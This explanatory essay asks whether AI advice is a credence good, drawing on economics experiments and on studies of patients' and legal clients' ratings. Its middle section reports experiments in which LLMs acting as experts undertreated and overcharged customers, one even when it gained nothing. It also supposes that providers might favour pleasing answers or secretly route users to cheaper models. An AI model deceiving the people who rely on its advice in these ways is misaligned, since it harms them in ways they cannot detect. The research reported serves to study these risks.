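# When people cannot judge expert advice from AI, and who else can

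## Advice whose quality stays hidden after it is used

A credence good is a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot assess even after using it. Economists coined the term for the services of mechanics and doctors, and later extended it to lawyers, financial advisers and other experts who know more than their customers. Advice from AI systems may also be a credence good. People now put medical, legal and technical questions to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that produce answers in ordinary language. An LLM writes about chest pain or a court summons as fluently as it writes about a recipe. A layperson, meaning someone without professional training in the field, often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one when reading it, and may still not know a year later. If the recipient (the person who bears the consequences of the advice, whether they asked for it or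 someone else asked for them) cannot judge it, it will go unjudged unless someone else does so.

### Search, experience and credence

The economist Phillip Nelson drew the first part of the distinction in a 1970 article, *Information and Consumer Behavior*. Restating it in a later article on advertising, he defines a "search quality" as one that the buyer can determine by inspection before the purchase, such as the style of a dress. An "experience quality" is one that the buyer cannot determine beforehand, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, which the buyer learns only after opening the can.

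Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a class for qualities that buyers cannot judge even after use. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give repair as the typical example. A car breaks down, the mechanic replaces the engine, and the car runs again. The owner can see that the car runs, but not whether a small adjustment to the old engine would have worked just as well.

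Nelson wrote about the *qualities* of a brand, which later economists shortened to search goods, experience goods and credence goods. Giving the whole product one label does little harm with tuna, where taste is most of what matters, but it is more likely to mislead with a page of advice, because one page can have qualities of all three kinds.

### What exactly the recipient does not know

When people say they can't tell whether advice was good, they may mean that they don't know whether it was correct, whether it was needed, or what would have happened without it. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A doctor can perform and read a scan correctly even though the patient never needed it, and a patient who did need a scan might have recovered without it.

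Most of the economics research concerns whether a service was necessary. Chiu and Karni (2020) note in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that customers can typically judge afterwards whether a service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. Winand Emons gives two examples in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*. New brake shoes work just as well if the old ones had years of use left, and a patient gets along just as well if the surgeon had no reason to remove the appendix. Economists call this overtreatment, which means providing more than the problem needs. In advice, it takes the form of a needless referral or procedure. The opposite is undertreatment, which in advice means false reassurance.

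Undertreatment sometimes becomes apparent because the problem persists, but a later problem may also be new. Emons points out that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last checkup, so the toothache does not prove that the dentist skipped anything. Similarly, if a chatbot tells someone that a headache is nothing to worry about and they fall seriously ill some months later, the illness may have begun after the conversation.

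Even an expert cannot observe what would have happened without the advice. A mechanic holding the old brake shoe knows whether it was worn, but nobody can observe how a particular patient would have fared had she never asked. A cough clears up in two weeks with or without the remedy that the LLM suggested. Researchers can estimate the difference advice makes by comparing many people who received it with many who did not, but they cannot determine it from a single case. The theory of credence goods assumes an expert who knows more than the customer about what the customer needs, but the expert also has to guess how the customer would have fared without the advice.

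Advice also differs from car repair because there is no obvious way to test whether it was sufficient. An owner can check a repair by seeing whether the car starts. Advice has no effect until the recipient acts on it, perhaps only in part, and the outcome then also depends on how other people respond.

### One answer to a tenant

Suppose a tenant who is two months behind on rent finds an eviction summons taped to the door, uploads a photo of it to a chatbot, and asks what to do. The chatbot's answer opens with a few kind sentences and gives the deadline for filing a written response with the court. It then recommends a defence based on defects in the landlord's notice, without mentioning the broken heating.

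The tenant can judge while reading whether the answer is clear, patient or condescending. These are search qualities, and no expert's opinion of them counts for more than the tenant's.

Checking the deadline takes a little work. The summons may state it, and if it does not, the tenant can look up the court's rules or telephone the clerk, so the deadline is still a search quality. If the tenant does not check and the chatbot's date was too late, the deadline becomes an experience quality, because the tenant learns of the mistake when the court rules for the landlord by default. If the date was too early, the tenant files ahead of time and probably never learns that it was wrong.

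Whether the defence was well chosen may never become clear. If the tenant loses, perhaps the notice was in order and the heating would have won the case, or perhaps nothing would have won it, since the tenant did owe the rent. If the tenant wins, the judge may have accepted the argument about the notice, or the landlord's lawyer may have failed to appear. The two sides may also settle in the corridor for six more weeks in the flat, in which case no court examines either argument. The case has all three unknowns: whether the argument about the notice was sound in law, whether the situation called for a defence at all rather than a repayment plan, and how the tenant would have done by turning up with no advice.

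A housing lawyer reading the same answer may see within a minute that the notice was a day short and the recommended defence is good, or that the defence is hopeless. So whether a piece of advice has "credence" qualities depends on the reader as well as the advice, and it is a matter of degree. Marketing practice already reflects this, as Rutgers Business School's *Customer strategy foundation* places purchases on a continuum by how easily buyers can evaluate them.

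A reader's place on that continuum depends on two things, and the first is knowledge. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a customer who can diagnose the problem himself, such as a patient with a medical education, may face no credence problem at all. Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. Chiu and Karni cite a 1993 finding by Domenighetti that the general population of the Swiss canton of Ticino had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. The natural explanation is that people who can judge a recommendation turn down surgery they do not need, but doctors' families may also be healthier to begin with, or surgeons may treat colleagues more cautiously.

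The other is the cost of checking. Chiu and Karni observe that some medical diagnoses require an invasive procedure, which makes a second opinion prohibitively expensive. Dulleck and Kerschbamer repeat the old advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. Asking costs nothing and establishes that he did replace something, but an owner who cannot recognise a worn part still doesn't know whether it needed replacing. Easy access to evidence helps only as far as the person can interpret it, and a tenant who downloads the housing statute has much the same problem.

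### The case for calling algorithmic advice a credence good

The most direct argument comes from an experiment in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), a discussion paper from the German research institute ZEW. The experiment tests the assumption that people who see an algorithm's recommendation can assess how good it is, for instance by comparing it with their own judgment. This would make the advice an experience good. Biermann, Horton and Walter find the assumption in much policy, including the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act.

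The experimenters recruited 1,263 people online and showed each of them 16 pictures containing between 942 and 3,084 dots, far too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed. In each round the participant guessed the number, saw an algorithm's estimate, and guessed again. Each guess earned 15 cents if it was perfect and less with every dot of error. The experimenters designed the algorithm so that its estimate was always too low. It counted the dots in three small patches near the edges and scaled up to the whole picture, but they had packed the dots more densely in the middle.

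In the baseline condition, participants received no explanation of the algorithm and never learned the true number. In all 16 rounds, their average second guess was closer to the algorithm's number than their average first guess, and the difference could have been chance in only one round. If they had been learning from use, their second guesses should instead have drifted away from the algorithm's number and up towards the true one. Even people whose first guess fell between the two numbers moved towards the algorithm's, although this took them further from the truth and cost them money. Biermann and colleagues conclude that people perceive such advice as a credence good.

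I think most readers of the numbers would say this shows less than the title suggests, because some people were not foolish to follow the algorithm.

In the first round, the picture contained roughly 1,600 dots, the algorithm's estimate was about 600, and the typical participant guessed about 400 (converted from the logarithms in the paper). Biermann and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm was somewhat better than the average participant at that point. A person can judge an adviser quite accurately and still rely on it because it is less wrong than they are. Some participants noticed the bias and wrote afterwards that the numbers seemed too low, while another wrote, "I figured that it was overestimating."

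In one variation on the experiment, participants saw the patches that the algorithm had sampled and read how it worked. They followed it less, and their guesses got worse. They apparently understood that the algorithm was biased, but not by how much, or how poor their own guesses were. In a second variation, participants learned the true number after every round, and their guesses improved. Biermann and colleagues doubt that these participants understood the algorithm any better. They could use the last picture's true count to estimate the next, for example by judging that the new picture held twice as many dots. This method requires an earlier result, which a tenant with only one eviction case doesn't have.

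The economists have since softened the claim. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) reports the same experiment with an added group, for a total of 1,565 participants, and no longer uses the term "credence good" in its title or abstract. The economists now advise caution about the absolute level of adherence, on which the 2022 conclusion rested, because it depends heavily on the task. Participants in the added group saw some pictures that suited the algorithm and some that did not, and received both the explanation and the true answers. They put more weight on the advice where it was good. So people can learn, at least to some extent, to tell good advice from bad when they are told how the adviser works and what the right answer was.

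In the classic account of credence goods, the seller can observe quality that the buyer cannot, which makes fraud possible and drives the models of how such markets behave. Biermann and colleagues took no position in 2022 on whether an algorithm's developer has that knowledge. With an LLM, the developer has usually not seen the tenant's question or checked the answer. The advice can therefore be a credence good for the recipient even when there is no informed seller.

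### The objection that checking is often cheap

A programmer who asks an LLM for a few lines of code can run them. A traveller can compare an answer about visas with the consulate's website, and the tenant can ring the clerk. People can check the answers to many of the questions they ask AI systems, so not all AI advice is a credence good. In 2022, Biermann and colleagues expected the term to apply where neither the person nor the algorithm is obviously better, not to all AI advice. They also warned that people might react differently to a more subjective task than counting dots.

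Researchers who study AI products sometimes treat quality as hidden after use and sometimes as visible, even within the same paper. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) write in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* that users often cannot verify a system's quality before or after use, but they assume that consumers in their simulated market do observe it after use.

The objection holds for this kind of advice in general, but it is weaker for the parts of an answer that matter most. People can check only what the answer includes. If the chatbot never mentioned a rent-assistance fund, the tenant has nothing to look up, and a layperson would find it hard to notice the omission. Checks also tend to show only whether a statement is correct. The clerk can confirm the filing date but will not say whether filing was the best move. Even code, the usual example of output that is easy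 to verify, can run perfectly and contain a security hole that its owner discovers only after a break-in, if at all.

Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to measure how often AI advice is wrong, or how often laypeople notice. They need a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct when they score the others. Biermann and colleagues had a perfect one because they had drawn the dots themselves. The court's rules would provide one for the tenant's deadline. For the choice of defence, researchers would have to ask several housing lawyers, who might disagree.

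## How markets behave when customers cannot judge the expert

Most advice has no certain reference standard, but economists can create one by building a small market and deciding what each customer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set out the standard version of such a market in 2006 and used it to work out when experts will exploit customers' ignorance and when prices alone will keep experts honest.

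### Two problems and two treatments

In the model, customers know that they have a problem but not whether it is major or minor. A car that won't start, for example, may need oil or a new engine. An expensive treatment fixes either problem, while a cheap one fixes only the minor problem. Experts post a price for each treatment, and customers compare the prices and either choose an expert or go without treatment. The expert then diagnoses the problem, always correctly, carries out one of the treatments and sends a bill. Customers must go through with the treatment once they have heard the diagnosis, so they cannot get a second opinion in the basic model.

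A car with a minor or major problem can get a cheap or expensive treatment, and it runs afterwards in every case except undertreatment, the cheap treatment for a major problem. Customers therefore notice undertreatment but not overtreatment, the expensive treatment for a minor problem. An expert can also overcharge by giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. Overcharging only moves money from customer to expert, whereas undertreatment and overtreatment waste it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that customers who expect inflated bills may put off repairs and check-ups, so overcharging can also cause waste in the long run.

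The kind of fraud that tempts an expert depends on what the customer can check. A mechanic whose customer can't check the work has no reason to fit an unneeded engine, because he can bill for one without fitting it. Overtreatment, which means doing unneeded work, becomes attractive only when the customer can check what was done.

Two rules limit the expert's choices. Under liability, the expert must solve the problem, so they cannot undertreat. Under verifiability, the customer can see and prove which treatment the expert gave, so the expert cannot overcharge. Even with both rules in force, customers don't know which treatment they needed.

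### The model in numbers

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, assigned numbers to the model to test it in a laboratory. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and the expensive one costs 6, and each problem is equally likely. Prices are whole numbers, and a customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used these numbers to derive what should happen when four self-interested experts compete for four customers and an expert without customers earns nothing.

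With neither rule, experts earn the most by always giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher of their two prices. Customers expect this and look only at the higher price. Half of them have a minor problem and gain 10, while the other half gain nothing and still pay. A customer therefore expects 0.5 × 10 minus the price, which beats 1.6 only if the price is 3 or less. Competition lowers the price to 3 but no further, since an expert who charged 2 would only break even. The customer then expects 5 − 3 = 2, and the expert earns 3 − 2 = 1.

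Under liability, the expert has to spend 6 on half the customers and 2 on the other half, an average of 4. Experts still bill everyone at the higher price, but competition brings that price down to 5. Each customer gets 10 − 5 = 5, and the expert earns an average of 5 − 4 = 1 per customer. Customers with minor problems pay for a treatment they did not receive, but they are still better off than customers are on average in the market without rules.

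Under verifiability, experts charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. They make a profit of 1 on either, so they gain nothing by giving the wrong treatment, and the theory assumes that experts with nothing to gain from cheating are honest. Customers pay 5 on average and again keep 5. An expert who charged 4 and 7 instead would make 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so customers should suspect undertreatment.

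The expert earns 1 in all three markets. Without the rules, each customer loses 3 on average, and competition keeps the experts from gaining any of it. The money is wasted because customers with major problems pay for a treatment that can't help them.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove in general that either rule makes the market fully efficient, as long as all customers are alike and can't leave after the diagnosis. They conclude that experts' information advantage alone cannot explain why they cheat. They see signs of both solutions in real markets. Many garages charge the same hourly rate for every job, which may give them similar margins on all of them, and health maintenance organisations in the United States give members medical care for a fixed price.

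Relaxing the conditions brings the waste back. At a flat price of 5, customers with minor problems subsidise those with major ones. If second opinions are cheap, a rival can offer the cheap treatment alone for 3 and draw away the customers with minor problems. The remaining experts must raise their prices, and some customers pay for two diagnoses when one would have been enough. Another kind of waste appears when some customers are more likely than others to have a major problem. A monopolist may then offer careful diagnosis at a high price to customers who probably have a minor problem, and sell the others the expensive treatment at a bargain price without an honest diagnosis.

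### What students did in the laboratory

In the 2011 experiment, 936 students played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. Dulleck and colleagues varied liability, verifiability, reputation (whether customers could recognise a seller from earlier rounds) and competition (whether customers could choose among the four sellers or met one at random). Combining these gave 16 versions of the market.

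Sellers who made no sale also received 1.6, unlike in Erlei's calculation. Without competition, sellers then have no reason to charge 3, which would earn them only 1. The theory therefore predicts no trade when neither rule applies. The table gives the results for the versions without reputation or competition. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains that the group achieved, with gains measured against what everyone would get by staying out.

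| Rule in force | Rate of trade | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |

Liability worked roughly as predicted, but verifiability made almost no difference, although it should have worked just as well. Verifiability depends on sellers setting prices that earn them the same margin on both treatments, and when treatments were verifiable, sellers did so only about 4 percent of the time. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because an honest seller and the customer would each gain 3 on average, but they give the seller a margin of 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one. Even the few sellers who set equal margins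 overtreated 40 percent of their customers who had minor problems.

With neither rule in force, 27 percent of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, at their own expense. Customers as a group still earned only about 1 per round without liability, less than they would have earned by not trading. They learned this slowly. After an undertreatment, 32 percent traded in the next round, compared with 57 percent after a successful treatment, but a customer with a minor problem will be satisfied even with a seller who undertreats everybody.

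Reputation helped mainly when neither liability nor verifiability applied. It raised trade from 45 to 63 percent and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 percent, but did not reduce undertreatment. Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought more customers into the market. With neither rule, though, sellers in competitive markets undertreated 73 percent of major problems, and efficiency was only 13 percent. Competition helped more under verifiability, where efficiency rose from 16 to 34 percent. Customers gained most when competition was combined with liability, with their earnings rising from 2.12 to 4.56 per round.

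Liability worked in the experiment partly because the game did not let sellers give an insufficient treatment. Outside the experiment, liability depends on customers noticing that a treatment was insufficient, complaining about it and proving it to a court.

### LLMs as experts and customers

Erlei ran the same market for a single round, using Anthropic's LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He first simulated 40 markets for each combination of rule and instruction, with LLMs playing all eight roles. All the LLM customers approached an expert when there was liability, and none did when there wasn't. Under liability, however, the experts mostly charged close to the monopoly price of 8 rather than 5.

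The LLM experts' honesty depended heavily on their instructions. Those told to maximise their own payoff cheated whenever they could, and those given no objective often cheated too. When Erlei told them to care about fairness or the total payoff, they became much more honest, though under some rules they still undertreated or overcharged. Without liability, this greater honesty did not increase trade, because the LLM customers could not see the instructions and stayed out of the market.

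Erlei then ran the market with about 300 people as customers and about 300 as experts. When neither rule applied, about two thirds of customers approached an expert, and roughly 30 percent of experts tried to cheat at least one customer. In a further experiment, human customers faced LLM experts instructed to care only about their own payoff. With neither rule, between 44 and 50 percent of customers approached them. Under liability, nearly 80 percent of customers approached an expert, whether the expert was a human or an LLM.

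The customers who avoided the LLM experts were right to. With neither rule in place, a group of four customers earned a total of 7.4 from human experts. With LLM experts, the group earned between −0.8 and 3.6, depending on what data the LLM had received. It would have earned 6.4 if all four had stayed out of the market. The LLM experts earned more than the human experts despite attracting fewer customers.

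One version of this experiment casts doubt on the theory of verifiability. After Erlei added 300 past choices by human customers to the LLM's prompt, the LLM posted prices of 4 and 8, a margin of 2 on each treatment. As the theory predicts, customers were willing to use it: some 67 percent approached the LLM, about the same share as approached human experts. But the LLM gave them all the cheap treatment, regardless of which treatment they needed, even though it gained nothing by doing so. Equal margins protect customers only if an expert with no reason to cheat is honest, and this LLM was dishonest without such a reason.

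Erlei had told these LLMs to be selfish, so the results are weak evidence of how an ordinary chatbot treats someone who asks it for help, but better evidence of what a seller could make an LLM do. In a last experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to an LLM and, in some versions, choose its objective. Many chose the total payoff over their own. Customers favoured those experts when they could see the choice, and the market became very efficient even without liability or verifiability. The gain disappeared when customers could not see the choice. Erlei guaranteed that the disclosed objective was the real one. Outside the laboratory, customers would have to take the provider's word for it, and Erlei suggests that disclosure may need some regulation to be credible.

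Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in all eight roles. They ran 50 single-round markets and 15 markets of 16 rounds for each condition. The LLM customers responded to price levels and ignored what the margins implied. In the single-round markets with verifiability, selfish experts on average posted prices of 5 and 9, which give equal margins, and no customer approached them. Experts with no stated objective posted 4 and 7, prices from which customers should expect undertreatment. Every customer approached them, and the experts undertreated those with major problems.

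Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers entered the market, but selfish experts kept undertreating nearly every major problem. In the comparable version of the 2011 experiment, which had competition but no rule or reputation, students undertreated major problems 73 percent of the time. Customers also tended to choose the cheapest seller. An LLM expert with any customers typically had about three of the four, compared with 1.5 for a student seller.

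Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds had no consistent effect. With experts that had no stated objective, it raised the combined earnings of a group's four customers from 103 to 184 over the 16 rounds. With selfish experts, it lowered them from 160 to 55. The figure of 160 is hard to explain, because four customers who stayed out would have earned only about 102, and customers who were always undertreated should have earned even less, about 1 each per round at the average price of roughly 4. Unless far more than half of the treated problems were minor, the true drop is probably smaller. Erlei and Meub found that the experts' instructions had a much larger effect, as Erlei had. Experts told to maximise the total payoff were almost always honest, but they charged so little that they lost money.

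Newer models have since replaced both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1, so the exact rates of fraud may already be out of date.

### Paying to prove quality or to check it

A good provider might try to solve the problem by proving its quality. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that is not peer-reviewed, models this with two firms that each choose whether to offer a low-quality or a high-quality AI. The high-quality AI makes fewer serious errors but is slower and costs more to run. A firm that offers it can buy a credible certificate, but only some users can understand it.

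An invented example shows why this can fail. Suppose that 1,000 users would each pay 20 cents more than the extra cost of running the better model if they knew it was better, and that a certificate costs $100. If 700 users understand the certificate, the firm gains $140, which covers the certificate. If only 300 do, the firm gains $60, which does not, so it earns more by offering the worse model, even though the better one would be worth $200 more to users as a whole than it costs to run. The preprint describes a similar "quality trap", in which both firms offer low quality although everyone together would be better off if one of them offered higher quality.

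The preprint compares three remedies. Standardised certificates help by increasing the number of users who can recognise quality and reward it. A minimum standard works directly but crudely, and liability makes low quality more expensive for the firm. The preprint is theoretical, so it can show that such a trap is possible but not whether today's AI market is in one. It also points out that even a truthful certificate is of little use to users who can't interpret it.

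Customers can also pay to check the expert. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models a single expert who must fix the problem but can exaggerate how serious it is. After the recommendation, the customer can buy information about the problem, and more accurate information costs more. Kim mentions that AI diagnostic tools and conversational search are making such checks cheaper.

In Kim's model, customers do better when checking the expert's recommendation has a moderate cost than when it is free. When checking is free, the customer will always check, so the expert can charge the full value of the treatment and keep all the gains. When checking costs something, the customer can credibly refuse to check an overpriced recommendation and walk away, so the expert has to cut the price of the expensive treatment to make checking worthwhile. Some cheating has to remain, because nobody would pay to check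 an expert who never cheated, and without checks the expert would start cheating again.

In Kim's model, customers know how accurate the check they buy is. Someone who uses a chatbot to check a mechanic's advice usually doesn't know how accurate the chatbot is, so they have a second piece of advice they can't judge. Kim's result also assumes a monopoly. In a town with several mechanics, competition might lower prices for customers, as the cost of checking does in Kim's model.

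### What an AI provider has to gain

A chatbot doesn't perform the surgery it recommends. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same whether its chatbot tells a user to see a surgeon or to rest for a week. In the model's terms, the margins are equal, so the provider, unlike a mechanic who sells engines, has no reason to prefer either recommendation. That difference would disappear if the provider took commissions from clinics or law firms, or sold them advertising.

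The provider may still profit from other features of the answer, such as how pleasant it is. Subscribers who like the answers are more likely to renew, and they can tell at once whether an answer is pleasant but may never learn whether it is right, so the provider has a reason to favour pleasing answers. Someone worried about a lump would usually rather hear that it is harmless, so an answer that keeps the customer may also leave them undertreated. This is an inference from the economic model, since none of these experiments measured how AI companies behave.

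Providers may also be tempted to save on computing. Suppose a company sells access to its best model but sends some questions to a cheaper one. If users can't tell which model answered, this is the market with neither rule, in which the expert charges the higher price and gives the cheap treatment. The provider overcharges everyone whose question it diverts. Easy questions still get equally good answers, just as the cheap treatment is enough for minor problems in the economic model. But the provider undertreats users whose questions needed the better model, and they may not notice. Verifiability would mean proof of which model answered. That would stop the overcharging, but users still wouldn't know whether their question needed the better model, or whether the better model got it right.

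Dulleck and Kerschbamer also assume that the expert always diagnoses correctly, and deliberately set aside differences in ability and effort. This omission matters more for AI than for mechanics. An LLM can give bad advice even when nobody profits from it. Suppose an honest expert charges 5 but mistakes one major problem in five for a minor one. The expert then solves 90 percent of all problems, so the customer expects to gain 9 − 5 = 4 instead of 5. Equal margins can't recover the missing 1, because the expert is already trying to give the right treatment. Liability could give the provider a reason to build a more accurate model by making it pay for mistakes, but only if someone discovers them.

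In the laboratory, customers saw their earnings after every round, and those whose treatment failed to fix a major problem knew immediately. Even then, many returned to the market and lost money. People who follow a chatbot's advice about a medical symptom or a lease don't get this immediate feedback.

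## What patients and clients can judge about human professionals

Researchers were comparing patients' and clients' opinions of their doctors and lawyers with other professionals' reviews of the records long before chatbots could give advice. They usually distinguish technical quality from interpersonal quality. Technical quality is whether the professional did the right thing, such as ordering the right test or giving legally correct advice. Interpersonal quality is whether the professional listened, explained things clearly and treated the person with respect.

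A doctor can be good at listening to patients and bad at prescribing for them. She may listen patiently for half an hour and then prescribe a drug that clashes with one the patient already takes. The patient can judge how well she listened, but won't notice that she never checked whether the two drugs clash.

### Older patients and their medical records

*Patients' global ratings of their health care* (Chang, Hays and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known test of whether patients' ratings follow technical quality. The study covered 236 vulnerable people aged 65 or older in two American managed care organisations (health plans that also organise their members' care). The patients rated their health care overall and answered questions about how well their doctors communicated.

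To measure technical quality, the researchers used a list of indicators covering 22 medical conditions. Each indicator names care that a patient in a given situation should receive. The researchers had enough information from medical charts and patient interviews to evaluate 207 of the indicators.

Patients whose doctors communicated better rated their care higher overall, but the ratings had no significant association with the technical quality of the care. Patients gave an average rating of 8 out of 10, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The patient satisfaction trap*, but received the recommended care 55 percent of the time.

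Those two averages don't contradict each other, since nobody has established what rating patients should give when they receive 55 percent of recommended care. It is more telling that patients who received more of the recommended care did not rate their care noticeably higher than patients who received less. But the study had only 236 patients, so it could have missed a weak association, and Chang and colleagues caution that the finding may not apply to younger people or those with other insurance.

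John Chang said in an announcement by RAND (2006), a research institute involved in the study, that understanding technical quality requires looking at medical records. The paper recommends using both records and patients' evaluations, because communication is also part of good care.

Asking patients directly about technical skill doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Evaluating Primary Health Care Performance from User Perspective in China*, a review of patient surveys, reports only a weak correlation between patients' perceptions of technical quality and the quality shown in medical records. One likely reason is that patients form a general impression of the doctor and apply it to every question. Fiscella, Franks and colleagues (2007) note that patients' scores for quite different aspects of a doctor's behaviour are highly correlated. A question about diagnostic skill may then mostly measure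 how much the patient likes the doctor.

### Satisfaction, spending and mortality

Health plans use satisfaction surveys to evaluate doctors and set their bonuses, so doctors could be rewarded for the wrong things. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) studied what later happened to satisfied patients, using a national American survey of 51,946 adults who had visited a doctor or clinic. They measured patients' satisfaction in one year and their medical care in the next. For 36,428 of these patients, they also had death records covering an average of 3.9 years.

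The satisfaction score combined patients' answers to five questions. In four, patients reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things in a way they could understand, showed respect and spent enough time with them. In the fifth, they rated their health care overall from 0 to 10. Fenton and colleagues then divided the patients into four groups by score and adjusted for age, income, insurance, health, earlier use of care and other differences.

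The most satisfied group spent 8.8 percent more on health care in total and 9.1 percent more on prescription drugs than the least satisfied group. Their odds of a hospital admission were 12 percent higher. Their odds of an emergency department visit were 8 percent lower, but that difference could have been chance. Their risk of death was 26 percent higher, although the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 5 to 53 percent.

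Fenton and colleagues suggest that overtreatment could explain this. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that do them little good, and doctors often agree. The patients leave happier but exposed to side effects and complications. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to provide services such as advanced scans for acute low back pain.

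The study is observational, so it cannot show that this is what happened. People who are seriously ill may depend more on their doctors, appreciate them more and also die sooner. Fenton and colleagues reply that the most satisfied patients reported better health on average, and that the difference in mortality grew to 44 percent when they excluded patients with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases. That makes illness a less likely explanation, but adjustment can only remove differences that the survey measured. Some people may also tend both to praise their doctors and to seek more treatment.

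Two details in the results are further reasons for caution. Before adjustment, second-year costs averaged $4,729 for the most satisfied patients and $4,646 for the least satisfied, a gap of less than 2 percent. The 8.8 percent figure therefore depends on the statistical model accounting correctly for how the groups differed. Mortality also didn't rise steadily with satisfaction. The two middle groups had about the same risk as the least satisfied, and only the most satisfied group had a noticeably higher risk. Critics have pointed to other studies in which satisfied patients did better, including some that found lower death rates in hospital.

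Fenton and colleagues didn't examine whether anyone's treatment was right, so they cannot say whether the extra admissions and prescriptions were unnecessary. The satisfied patients may have received better care, worse care or just more of it. Still, the result is a reason not to use satisfaction as a proxy for good outcomes.

### Legal clients and the files on their cases

Lawyers' clients often know they can't judge the work. Consumers interviewed for Vanilla Research's *Quality in Legal Services Research* felt largely unable to assess a solicitor's quality, partly because they rarely use one. One interviewee said of solicitors that "we just hope and presume that they're going to give us the right information".

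*Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) compared the quality of work done by solicitors' firms and non-profit advice agencies, as judged by clients and by other lawyers. Between 1997 and 1999, the legal aid scheme in England and Wales paid both groups to help clients with problems such as debt, housing and welfare benefits. Most of the agencies' staff were not lawyers.

The researchers sent a questionnaire to 3,052 clients and received 867 usable replies. For the professional assessment, they chose seven experienced solicitors from 170 applicants and trained them to mark closed case files on a five-point scale. The solicitors judged, among other things, whether the advice was legally correct, comprehensive and timely. The middle mark, "threshold competence", was the minimum acceptable standard. A second reviewer marked about a quarter of the files to check that the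 marking was consistent.

| Assessment | Solicitors' firms | Nonlawyer agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who rated the service excellent or very good | 70% | 76% |
| Clients who rated it poor or very poor | 13% | 8% |
| Files marked above threshold competence | 24% | 41% |
| Files marked below threshold competence | 25% | 25% |

Clients and reviewers both rated the nonlawyers higher, so the clients as a group got the order right. They did better than the patients in Chang's study. But clients saw only a small difference, while reviewers saw a large one. The difference in clients' ratings was only borderline statistically significant after adjustment for other influences on satisfaction, including whether the client had won money and whether the adviser had explained how long the case was likely to take.

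In the bottom rows of the table, the reviewers rated a quarter of the files in each group below standard, while only 8 to 13 percent of clients called the service poor. Some clients were probably content with substandard work, but the figures don't prove it, because the clients who answered and the files the reviewers read were different samples, and most clients never replied.

The reviewers' assessments had weaknesses too. They could not mark the files blind, because the names on the letters would have shown who had handled the case, and they didn't speak to the advisers. All seven were solicitors, which could have biased them towards their own profession, but they gave the nonlawyers higher marks. They also could not easily judge how an adviser had treated the client, since a file with a clear letter in it may not show that the client left the office in tears.

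Moorhead and colleagues conclude that we can learn very little from clients' views about whether advice was correct and the help appropriate. Their study also gives some evidence that quality can suffer when providers compete on what clients can see. They randomly assigned the solicitors' firms to three payment schemes. Firms that received a fixed sum for a minimum number of cases, the scheme closest to price competition, did the worst work. The researchers warn that unrestrained competition could lower quality generally, because providers would cut the parts of the service that clients cannot assess.

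Legal aid in England and Wales still uses this kind of check. The Legal Aid Agency's *Independent PR Process Document* describes how panels of experienced independent practitioners assess the standard of legal aid providers' work.

### Actors with a prepared problem

Even an expert reader can't make up for the fact that the professional under review wrote the records. Suppose a man sees a doctor about discomfort in his chest, and the doctor doesn't ask whether climbing stairs makes it worse. The doctor records indigestion and prescribes an antacid. A reviewer of the file sees a reasonable treatment and nothing to suggest that the problem was the man's heart.

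Standardised patients, who are people trained to portray a specific case, solve this problem. Before the visit, researchers write the case, including the symptoms, the history and the answers to questions a doctor might ask. They also list what a competent doctor should ask and do. Afterwards, they compare what happened with that list. If the script describes heart disease, an antacid is the wrong treatment even if the doctor's notes make it look sensible. Every doctor also sees the same case, so none scores worse for having sicker patients.

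Moorhead and colleagues used the same method with what they called model clients. They recruited four people from acting and market research, taught them detailed scenarios about debt, employment, housing and personal injury, and planned visits to 45 of the advice providers. The providers had agreed to be visited but didn't know when or by whom. Afterwards the model clients rated how welcome they had felt and whether the adviser seemed interested, and wrote down exactly what the adviser had told them. The solicitors who had reviewed the case files were better able to judge the advice itself, and did so from these reports.

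In the visits, unlike in the files, the reviewers had more concerns about the nonlawyers' advice than about the solicitors', although the difference was not statistically significant. Moorhead and colleagues think the two results differed because volunteers often handled the first interview at the agencies, while the files mostly showed the work of paid specialists.

The model clients also had trouble getting advice at all in 10 of the 45 planned visits. Five solicitors' firms refused to see them, and at five of the 12 nonlawyer agencies they got in only by persisting through closed offices and long queues. Moorhead and colleagues expect that many real clients would have given up. Neither the files nor the questionnaire could have revealed this problem, because people who give up have no case file and don't receive a satisfaction survey.

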